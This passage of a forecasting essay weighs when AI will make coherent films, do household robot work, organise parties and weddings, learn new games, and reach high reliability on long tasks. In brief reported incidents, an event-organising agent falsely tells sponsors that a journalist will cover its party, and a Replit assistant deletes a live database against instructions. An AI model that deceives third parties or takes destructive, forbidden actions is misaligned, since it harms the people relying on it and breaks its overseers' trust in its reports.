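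ByteDance's sales examples give a rough idea of how often clips fail. In September it began offering cheap drafts, which users can inspect before paying for a final version. One example in IT之家's *Seedance 2.5 上线 Draft 模式*, a Chinese news report, assumes four tries to get a usable five-second shot, and another assumes 20. The stated savings of 57% and 77% both imply that a draft costs about 18% as much as a final clip. ByteDance evidently expects its customers to discard most clips, though these examples aren't measured failure rates.

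### AI films in cinemas

AI has already generated all the images for feature films, but with a lot of human work. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film, opened in Los Angeles on December 4, 2026. AI generated every image, while people supplied the voices and music. In CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, director Zack London said that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If only ten of them worked those hours for 50 weeks, the film took 30,000 hours of labour.

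Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) describes the film as a series of vignettes. This form suits current video generators because fewer characters and places have to stay consistent throughout the film.

*Sanxingdui*, a 100-minute AI-generated Chinese film, is due in cinemas in October. It took more than two years and over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) to make, according to Global Times' *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*. Its makers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, about 200 for each second of the finished film. Reviewers checked it frame by frame, because faults that nobody noticed on a phone were obvious on a cinema screen. The team also reworked the whole film at least five times, partly because the tools kept improving.

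Shorter films show similar signs of human effort and careful choice of subject. The IndieWire reporter Brian Welk watched six hours of AI shorts as a festival juror. According to gen-ai.news' summary of his account, *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026), the storytelling often fell short of the technology, and many films used dreamlike images, which may partly hide what the models do badly. Viewers can't be sure, for example, that a changing face in a dream is a mistake.

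All this is good evidence that AI can replace cameras and sets, but weak evidence that it can meet Cotra's milestones, which allow only one paragraph of human input.

### The arithmetic of a 60-shot film

Sixty shots of four seconds make a 4-minute film, and 60 shots of ten seconds make a 10-minute one. If each shot is free of visible faults with probability p, and the shots are independent, the chance of a faultless film is

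p^60

If each shot has a 95% chance of succeeding, the film has a 5% chance of being faultless. If each shot has a 99% chance, the film's chance rises to 55%. For the film to have a 50% chance, each shot must succeed 98.8% of the time, far above the 25% assumed in ByteDance's first example.

Retries can make up for this if the checking is perfect. With p = 25%, an agent that can try each shot up to 20 times will find a good version 99.7% of the time, which gives the whole film an 83% chance of success. It would need only about four tries per shot on average.

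Real checkers make mistakes. Let a be the share of good takes that the checker accepts and m the share of bad takes that it wrongly accepts. If the agent retries until the checker accepts a take, the probability that the accepted take is good is

q = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · m)

The film then has a chance of q^60. The table assumes that the checker accepts 90% of good takes.

| Bad takes the checker misses | Faultless film if 25% of takes are good | Faultless film if 90% of takes are good |
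|---|---|---|
| All (no checking) | Practically 0 | 0.2% |
| 10% | Practically 0 | 48% |
| 1% | 14% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |

Most of a weak generator's output is bad, so only an extremely good checker can reliably pick out what is usable. As the generator improves, a mediocre checker becomes enough. Progress in either therefore makes the other more useful, and film quality could rise suddenly after years in which almost every long film had an obvious fault.

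Money is not the main obstacle. With p = 25% and a checker that misses 1% of bad takes, the agent would make about 260 takes to produce ten minutes of video. At Google's price, that many ten-second takes would cost around $180, less than almost any filmmaker would charge for the same length.

As with mathematical proofs, repeated attempts aren't independent, so a generator that can't draw a particular stunt will fail at it 20 times in a row. But faults aren't independent either, so a film with one may have ten, which leaves more films with none. Many faults are also inconsistencies between shots. A man's coat may change from blue to grey, for example, and a checker can miss the mistake unless it compares the shots. However, viewers tolerate more faults than this calculation allows for, and Cotra's 4-minute test rules out only glaring ones.

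### How close the two milestones are

As of August 13, Cotra thought AI had not met the 4-minute test but was on track to do so by the end of the year. According to Planned Obsolescence, the AI models that helped her score the forecasts rated AI as very close to passing, and one initially rated the test as met. When she asked for examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She also would not have been very surprised to see the 10-minute film by December. She decided she had set the two tests too close together, because most of the difficulty might lie in making four coherent minutes.

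The longer clips and lower prices since August make the first test easier to pass. An agent that plans, reviews and retries also seems able to pass it, since four minutes of video need only a few scenes and two faces. The second test is harder, and not only because it requires a longer film. A festival programmer has already rejected films that were faultless but dull, so a film like the accepted ones must also have some idea behind it.

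As with the software milestone, failed attempts should count too, because a person who generates a hundred films and shows the best one has done the checking, and a person who rewrites the prompt after each attempt has directed the film.

### Weak checks and strong demand

Programs can check some aspects of a video by comparing faces, detecting cuts and looking for objects that vanish, though video has no equivalent of a proof checker. The judge that Lu and colleagues used agreed fairly well with human reviewers, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It did worst when a reverse shot revealed a side of the room that viewers had not seen. Developers can train generators and agents to do better on all these measures.

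Storytelling is much harder to check than continuity. A judge model can detect whether each planned event appears on screen, but people disagree about whether a scene is moving or a joke is funny. An agent trained to score well with one judge model might make competent films that all feel alike. Continuity should therefore improve faster than storytelling.

Demand partly makes up for the weaker checks, because customers give developers money and a steady supply of data on which clips people choose to keep. A week after Seedance 2.0 came out, users still faced queues of over ten hours every day, and almost everyone in China's short-drama industry used it, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*, a Chinese business report. Advertisers are another large market.

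But most of them don't want a whole film from a one-paragraph prompt. Google presents 15 seconds as long enough for a complete advertisement, and Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references so that professionals can control the result. Companies may therefore improve editing and control before they try to replace the director. Despite strong demand, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that OpenAI has retreated from video.

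### Films by the end of 2031

If the longest single pass doubled every year from 30 seconds in mid-2026, it would reach 16 minutes by mid-2031, or just under three minutes if it doubled every two years. Seedance's last doubling took less than half a year, but one product's jump is a poor basis for a five-year trend. A 16-minute pass would also need about 1,000 times as much computation for full attention as a 30-second one. Even at the slower rate, a single pass could hold a complete scene, so the storyboard would have far fewer clips to connect.

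Both of Cotra's milestones therefore look very likely by the end of 2031 at the present pace, and the shorter one could come within weeks. The methods already exist in rough form, and each part is improving. Agents also get better as language models improve, even when the video generator stays the same.

A feature film is less certain. A film with 1,200 shots would have an even chance of showing no visible fault only if each shot succeeded 99.94% of the time. Audiences overlook continuity errors in ordinary films, so an AI feature wouldn't have to be perfect, but it would have to keep strangers interested for 100 minutes, and developers have little feedback to train on for that. Short dramas could supply some, because a platform can record when each viewer stops watching. That feedback would teach a model how to hold attention for two minutes at a time, but perhaps not how to prepare an ending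 an hour in advance. By the end of 2031, AI will probably be able to make a watchable feature from a one-paragraph description, but the odds that it will be able to make a good one are closer to even.

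## Physical work, organising events and other candidates

AI's record in mathematics and code is a poor guide to when it will gain several other abilities that would impress people. Some of these abilities involve physical objects or other people, which makes mistakes harder to undo. A robot that drops a plate has broken it, and a caterer who receives the wrong order from an agent may well deliver it, whereas an agent that makes films can easily discard a bad shot and try again. Other abilities lack a clear test of success.

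### What robots can do alone

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, rated 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. For each task it considered the best robot of any shape, and it ignored anything a robot did under human control.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting cables and seabeds underwater |
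| Small-scale use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with severe limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

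Robots are better at moving around than at handling things, because moving around needs less precision. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but with the same error it would miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse robots handle objects successfully more than 99% of the time because the owner can arrange the whole building around them. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but this matters less than one might expect because they can work 20 hours a day.

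The main difficulty is transfer, the roboticists' term for handling objects and rooms that were not in the training data. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and the customers accepted 99% of them, but towels differ little from one another. Robots from Physical Intelligence, a leading developer, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, though a developer who chooses the task and the room can get far better results.

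Driverless cars are the most advanced example of AI controlling physical movement. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company now operates in 15 American cities. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that crashes involving its cars tripled in the county in 2025, while Waymo's own figures for crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023. The crash rate is the better measure of ability, since a larger fleet can have more crashes even if each car drives more safely.

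### Why data and hardware slow robots down

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movements, so developers must create one. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the developer trains a model on the recordings. The robot may still fail if the table, the lighting or an object such as a sock is different. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

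Simulation is cheaper, but it produces what Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a robot can practise a routine many times in a virtual room and perform it very well, then crash at an unexpected kerb. Companies are therefore collecting real-world data. AgiBot, in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store, where people steer robots through tasks. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, pays workers to wear sensors on the job.

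Selling robots could ease the shortage of training data. One robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains videos. Better robots would then attract more buyers, and the additional robots would collect more data. This could speed up progress even if AI did no AI research.

Hardware has become much cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. Durability and touch have improved less. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent every three seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in a little over two years. No robot hand can find a single grain of sand by touch, as people can. Holson had assumed robots would need a sense of touch to turn a key or spread peanut butter, and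 was surprised when Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone.

Progress in language models helps with physical work, but the gains are still limited. Anthropic had its models supervise a separate model that turns camera images into arm movements. Even with the best supervisors, the combined system did slightly worse overall than the movement model alone, although the strongest supervisors already helped with tasks that the movement model could not do by itself.

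### Robots in the home

People can already hire a humanoid robot to clean their home, but a person usually steers it. Tau Robotics began offering this service in San Francisco in summer 2026. Remote operators in virtual-reality headsets do much of the work, according to *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*, a Serbian news report from Kurir. When a MarketWatch journalist tried two of the robots in October, they vacuumed, dusted and washed floors fairly well but had trouble loading a dishwasher.

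1X's $20,000 NEO robot also depends on people. The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day in October 2025 and saw it finish nothing without an operator, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected NEO to do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not well at first. SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* says the first owners' robots can do only basic chores alone, and owners can book a 1X employee to control them for the rest. The critic Gary Marcus had predicted that home humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product," according to the forum post *2025 in AI predictions*. That was a little too harsh, since people can buy NEO, but he was right about how little it could do alone.

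Demonstrations have nevertheless improved faster than experts expected. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids and thought the hardest might take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says "at least six," which means 2032 or later. He remains cautious because Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but he could not buy a ride until 2024. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, is far more optimistic and expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

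There is little evidence on which to base a constant-pace forecast for robots. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots takes either large simulations or real machines, and someone has to put everything back in place after each attempt. Researchers therefore have few long records of test scores.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that the time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. Five years at that rate would bring an eightfold improvement, whereas doubling every seven months would bring an improvement of about 380 times. Physical Intelligence's robots failed about 48% of the time on Holson's challenges, and an eightfold improvement would cut that to 6%. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot that could fold laundry and clean with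 more than 90% reliability would find a large market, so even the slower rate might be enough. But the robots had trained for the tasks in those challenges, and they would start from a higher failure rate in a stranger's kitchen.

A fair test for 2031 would put robots in 100 homes that the maker did not choose. Without a remote operator, they would have to clean the kitchen after dinner and fold a load of laundry, and succeed on at least 90% of days for a month. A trial of this size is realistic, since a company in Wuhan announced plans in June to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). If progress continues at a constant pace, robots seem slightly more likely to fail this test than to pass it by the end of 2031, mainly because nobody has shown that they can reliably do the harder half of the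 work in unfamiliar homes.

### Organising a party or a wedding

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast about an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year. The AI would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order suitable food, a cake and decorations within a budget. She gave about a 20% chance that it would be able to organise a typical wedding with 100 guests, which would also involve booking a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and planning the seating and a schedule of toasts.

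In August, Cotra called the party "unclear" and the wedding "very clearly far" from done. Planned Obsolescence says the party ought to be easy, because AI seems able to do every part of it, but nobody had documented a case. Two models helped her score the forecasts. Anthropic's Fable answered that it had probably happened unnoticed, and OpenAI's Sol answered that it had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. She added that an agent might already be able to organise a party if someone spent more on the software and computing than a child's party is worth.

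Agents have organised several events for adults, with mixed results. In June 2025, four agents aimed to gather 100 people but got 23 to come to a story reading in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. A year later, agents from the same project held a showcase for 15 people. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* mentions a cake that read "Feild Day" and an agent that stalled twice during live sequences. In Manchester, an agent called Gaskell threw a party that a journalist enjoyed. AInauten's *An AI bot invited me to its party in Manchester*, a summary of the journalist's account, says that the promised food never came and that the agent had falsely told sponsors the journalist would cover the event.

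*Our AI threw its own party*, by the start-up GatherMind, describes something much closer to Cotra's milestone. The company says its agents spent 22 days arranging a party for 20 guests, booked eight vendors and coped with three cancellations by photographers. If this is accurate, AI can probably organise a child's party too. But GatherMind sells this service, and outsiders can't tell how often its staff stepped in.

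An AI that can do each part of organising an event might still fail at the whole job, and one reason is the number of parts. Suppose a party involves 30 arrangements, a wedding involves 150, and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, everything goes right at 74% of parties but only 22% of weddings. A human planner also makes mistakes, but usually notices them in time, for example by calling the caterer the day before.

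The parts also depend on each other. If ten more guests accept, the planner may have to change the food, the tables and perhaps the room. Other people take days to answer, misunderstand, or change their minds, so the agent must keep track of what each person thinks has been agreed. Some mistakes stay hidden until the day itself, as in Manchester. The agent also can't make up for a low success rate by trying many times and keeping the best result, as AI does in mathematics, because the wedding happens only once.

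For organising events, the closest measured trend comes from tests of agents using websites and ordinary computer programs. In 2025, METR found that time horizons on these tests were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate and lagged by about two years. On that trend, agents in late 2028 would handle booking sites about as well as they handled code in late 2026. The tests don't include problems such as a florist who stops replying, so this forecast covers only the clerical part of organising an event.

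By 2031, an AI agent could convincingly demonstrate success by organising ten weddings of about 100 guests each, announced in advance. The couples would answer its questions about taste and money, no other person would help it, and at least nine couples would say afterwards that they would use it again. This seems likely if progress continues at a constant pace, because the work is mostly messages and records, which suit language models, and five years is plenty of time for agents to get better at checking their work.

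### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games are a good test of whether AI can learn something new without special training. Cotra's easier milestone was for an AI to play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old, using only general-purpose software and no training aimed at the game. AI has met this milestone. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

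Cotra thinks the fairest way to compare Claude with a child is by how much computation each needs, and that Claude does better by this measure. She puts a child's brain at around 10^15 operations a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations per token. Both estimates are very rough, but they would make fifty hours of a child's play equal to about 450 million tokens. Pokémon is an old game with many guides online, so a model may do well partly by reproducing what was in its training data.

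The harder milestone removes that advantage. It requires AI to win Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, about as often as a top player who has spent 50 hours on it, without having trained on guides. Even with software built specially for the game, one project's agents won only 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra judged this performance well below the milestone's standard.

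Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a more direct test of learning. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complicated board game called Earthborne Rangers so researchers can see whether they improve. As of July, Epoch AI had found little evidence that they did. This fits Patel's argument that AI doesn't learn on the job.

The trend in learning itself is flat, so a constant-pace forecast would show no improvement. But better models may not need to learn much, because general reasoning is improving strongly, and a model that reasons well enough could play a new game expertly from the rules alone. For 2031, forecasters should therefore use a game released after the model's training ended and score separately whether the AI matches a top player after 50 hours and whether it wins clearly more often in the last ten hours than in the first ten. Matching a top player looks very likely at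 the present pace. The odds of clear improvement during play are closer to even, because it may depend on a method that researchers haven't found yet.

### Writing games, books and screenplays

Cotra also asked whether AI could create games. The easier milestone is a visual novel, an illustrated story in which the player makes choices. It must offer at least two hours of play, be as good as the worst ones people still buy on the online store Steam, and come from a one-paragraph prompt. Both of her AI helpers thought this had probably happened by August, because Steam sells several visual novels whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of these took more human effort than writing one paragraph, but she thought a good agent could meet the milestone. AI had not met the harder milestone, which is a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*,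 an admired game built on wordplay, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*.

Interactive stories are in one way harder to write than films. Ten choices between two options give 1,024 routes, and the story should make sense on all of them. An agent can partly check a story by running a program that plays every route and finds dead ends, but the program can't tell whether a puzzle is clever or an ending is satisfying.

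An Epoch AI researcher tested whether AI could do his job and found that it could not yet handle even short professional writing. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could write one of his articles well enough to use, with two rounds of comments from colleagues, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. He gave only a 50% chance that by mid-2028 it could do even the seemingly trivial job of copying an article to two websites, because it kept mishandling the footnotes.

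### The bet on ten tasks

The best-known wager on abilities of this kind is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made the bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
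- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four would stretch the best people alive: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet so that the result would not depend on hardware. Judges chosen by both men will decide whether AI could do each task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems would not count. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. Brundage would therefore need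 a 91% chance of winning to break even. Soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The bet is still open, and AI looks much stronger on some of the tasks than it did when the bet was made, most clearly on translating proofs. The two men later narrowed this task to 20 papers that build on existing formal libraries, and AI agents have since translated thousands of pages of mathematics into Lean. The judges might also accept one of the mathematical results of 2026 as a Nobel-quality discovery, but that task allows little or no human involvement, and people guided the search that produced the most famous results.

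Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If AI can't write prize-quality books or screenplays by the end of 2027, it must succeed at all the other eight, including the one on new video games. Even with a 90% chance on each, it would succeed at all eight only 43% of the time if the results were independent. They probably aren't, since a more capable model would help with every task, but Marcus still seems more likely to win.

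Four more years of progress at a constant pace would considerably improve AI's chances, and by the end of 2031 it will probably be able to do at least eight of the ten. Books and screenplays are the most doubtful because, as with feature films, developers have no easy way to score what makes them good. A forecaster could test the books by asking experienced literary judges to rank ten AI novels mixed with ten from recent prize shortlists, without saying which are which, and checking whether at least three of the AI novels place in the top ten.

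## How far benchmark scores predict reliable work

A couple who ask an AI agent to plan their wedding need it to succeed the one time they use it. Most of the trends that forecasters extend measure the share of test tasks that AI systems pass, which is an easier standard. To use a benchmark forecast to predict how well AI will do at work, forecasters need to know why scores are usually higher than success rates on the job, and how long that gap will last.

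### Why scores run ahead of work

Benchmark tasks such as METR's usually come with complete instructions and every file the agent needs, while paid work often depends on knowing things like what the client disliked last year. The first version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that AI did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

Automatic grading adds another bias. As Thomas Kwa explains for METR, developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks tends to resemble a model's training more than ordinary work does, even if nobody has leaked the answers. Avoiding this is hard because the benchmark's makers would need more realistic tasks than the AI companies have.

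A model may also have seen some of the test tasks in training. When METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by about 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a few of them happened to suit this model.

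Some benchmark tasks are faulty. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require an agent to reproduce a published study from its code and data. Once agents scored close to 100%, the researchers searched the agents' logs and found 15 errors, such as wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the result. Weaker agents had not got far enough to reveal these problems.

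Benchmark flaws can make scores too high, as shortcuts do, or too low, as wrong answer keys do. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected the tasks and added new ones, the best agent still scored 100%. Leading agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark did not cover, so the flaws did not explain the high scores in this case. The software around the model mattered much more. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex and 51% in a program called CORE-Agent. A company with poor agent software may therefore get far less from a model than the model's best score suggests.

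Benchmarks and real work may differ most in what counts as a good result. A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but Kwa points out that some work is worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are expensive or hard to find. He adds that when people have to step in half as often, their work falls by less than half, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

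### What reliability studies measure

Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Researchers can tell them apart by running each task several times.

Pass@k is the average chance of at least one success in k runs, and it follows the same formula as repeated attempts at a proof. Pass^k is the average chance that all k runs succeed. For a task on which each independent run succeeds with probability p, that chance is p^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the success rate on a single attempt as central, because users should not have to ask repeatedly. With five runs, A succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks but every time on only 33%, while B scores 80% on both measures. B would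 be easier to use, because people would soon learn which tasks to give it. A would suit someone who can use a proof checker to find and discard the failures.

Real agents fall between having the same chance of passing every task and getting the same result every time on each task. In one set of repeated runs in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the agent passed 19.3% of single attempts and passed 13.8% of tasks on all five attempts. If it had had the same 19.3% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all five times. The agent could therefore do some tasks dependably and most not at all. But of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time, so many of the passes in a single run could have been on tasks it did unreliably.

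*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Narayanan's group, is the broadest study. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring whether agents behave the same way when they repeat a task, cope with small changes such as a reworded request, predict when they are likely to fail, and avoid serious harm when they do. Narayanan's point that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy is based on these results.

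The slow rise depends partly on the definition of consistency. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the score falls from 0.64 to 0. This measure suits researchers who want to separate reliability from ability, but an employer cares about success every time, and the same improvement raises the chance of five successes in a row from 0.001% to about 3%. The study shows that agents remain unpredictable, but not that they have stopped getting better at repeating a job successfully. When Nadgir and colleagues repeated CORE-Bench with five OpenAI models, the most accurate model was also the most consistent.

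Agents are bad at judging their own work. Nadgir and colleagues asked their agents after each task how confident they were. The agents had succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their reported confidence separated successes from failures no better than guessing, so a person could not use it to decide which results to check.

Other agents stop too early. In *DeployBench* (2026), five models tried to get published research software running on a bare machine. Pass rates ranged from 8% to 51%, and in 102 of the 181 failures the agent ended the attempt itself. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours to speed up a server for a language model. They sometimes found a good set-up and then left the server in a worse or broken state.

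More reasoning does not reliably make agents more accurate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of more than 21,000 runs in which greater reasoning effort lowered accuracy more often than not.

The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A benchmark might count this as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer. The researchers keep their safety score out of the overall average because good behaviour 99% of the time could hide a catastrophe in the other 1%.

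### Two models of failure on long tasks

Toby Ord and Jacob Hilton each proposed a simple explanation of why AI fails on long tasks, and a forecaster can use either to estimate the 99% horizons that METR does not publish.

Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, assumes that every stretch of work carries the same risk. A task is a chain of steps, and one failed step ruins the whole. If t is the length of the task and h the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

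p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 24-hour one, because the longer task consists of two 12-hour stretches and the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each. The longest task it can complete with 99% reliability is h × log₂(1/0.99), where h is the horizon. That is 0.0145 × 720 minutes, or about 10 minutes.

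Hilton assumes that the hardest step decides. Longer tasks have more steps, so they are more likely to include a very hard one. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he represents this with random numbers. A task gets a quantity of them in proportion to its length, a model gets a quantity in proportion to its ability, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the model's chance equals its share of the numbers:

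p = 1/(1 + t/h)

The agent with a 12-hour horizon now has a 33% chance of completing a 24-hour task. It has a 99% chance on tasks that are 1/99 as long as its horizon, or about 7 minutes.

Hilton notes that Ord's model ignores an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that his own ignores failures on easier steps. The two models still give similar results for a 12-hour horizon, so someone who knew only these two might think the 99% horizon was fairly certain.

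METR's data suggest a much lower figure. Hilton's formula is METR's own curve with the slope β set to 1, and he found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models up to early 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. On METR's curve, the horizon at any success rate p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so β must be about 0.59 to reduce 720 minutes to 70. At 99%, the bracket is 1/99, and the same β gives about 20 seconds.

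| Curve for a 12-hour 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk throughout (Ord) | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 minutes |
| Hardest step decides (Hilton) | 3 hours | 1 h 20 min | 7 minutes |
| METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Falling risk, fitted to the same two horizons | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 seconds |

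The last row comes from a curve that Hamilton (2026) fitted to METR's data. The curve replaces t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^k. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped his assumption that the risk is constant.

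The difference between people and AI matters most on very long tasks. If a person (k = 0.37) and an AI (k = 0.6) both had a 12-hour horizon, the person would complete a 96-hour task 22% of the time and the AI 9%. The difference may arise because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also suggests that it could be statistical, because the human data mix people of different abilities, and this alone makes the curve fall more slowly.

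### Why high reliability is so uncertain

The data cannot show which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for the other seven. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, but at very high success rates Hamilton's gives horizons 10 to 100 times shorter than METR's. Ord concludes that horizons for 99% success are "deeply uncertain".

The 20 seconds in the table therefore comes from a fitted curve, not a measurement. It depends heavily on a few surprising failures on easy tasks, because METR's fitting method flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. METR tested this by recalculating the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the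 real ones.

An agent may not have a 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to task length, such as misreading a request, it can't reach 99% success even on the shortest tasks. METR cites research suggesting that even people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so a perfect result would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is higher than 99%. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks contain errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have no 99% horizon. CORE-Bench Hard, an existing benchmark, had errors in a third of its tasks.

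This uncertainty can shift a forecast by years. Suppose all horizons keep doubling at the same rate from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If they double every seven months, AI would complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time by late 2029 on Ord's original model, but only by late 2032 on METR's curve. If they double every four months, the dates are early 2028 and late 2029. AI would therefore reach this standard before the end of 2031 on either curve at the faster pace, but at the slower pace, whether it does depends on a part of the curve nobody has measured.

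### The Remote Labor Index

Another approach is to test AI on work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few long ones raised the average to 29 hours.

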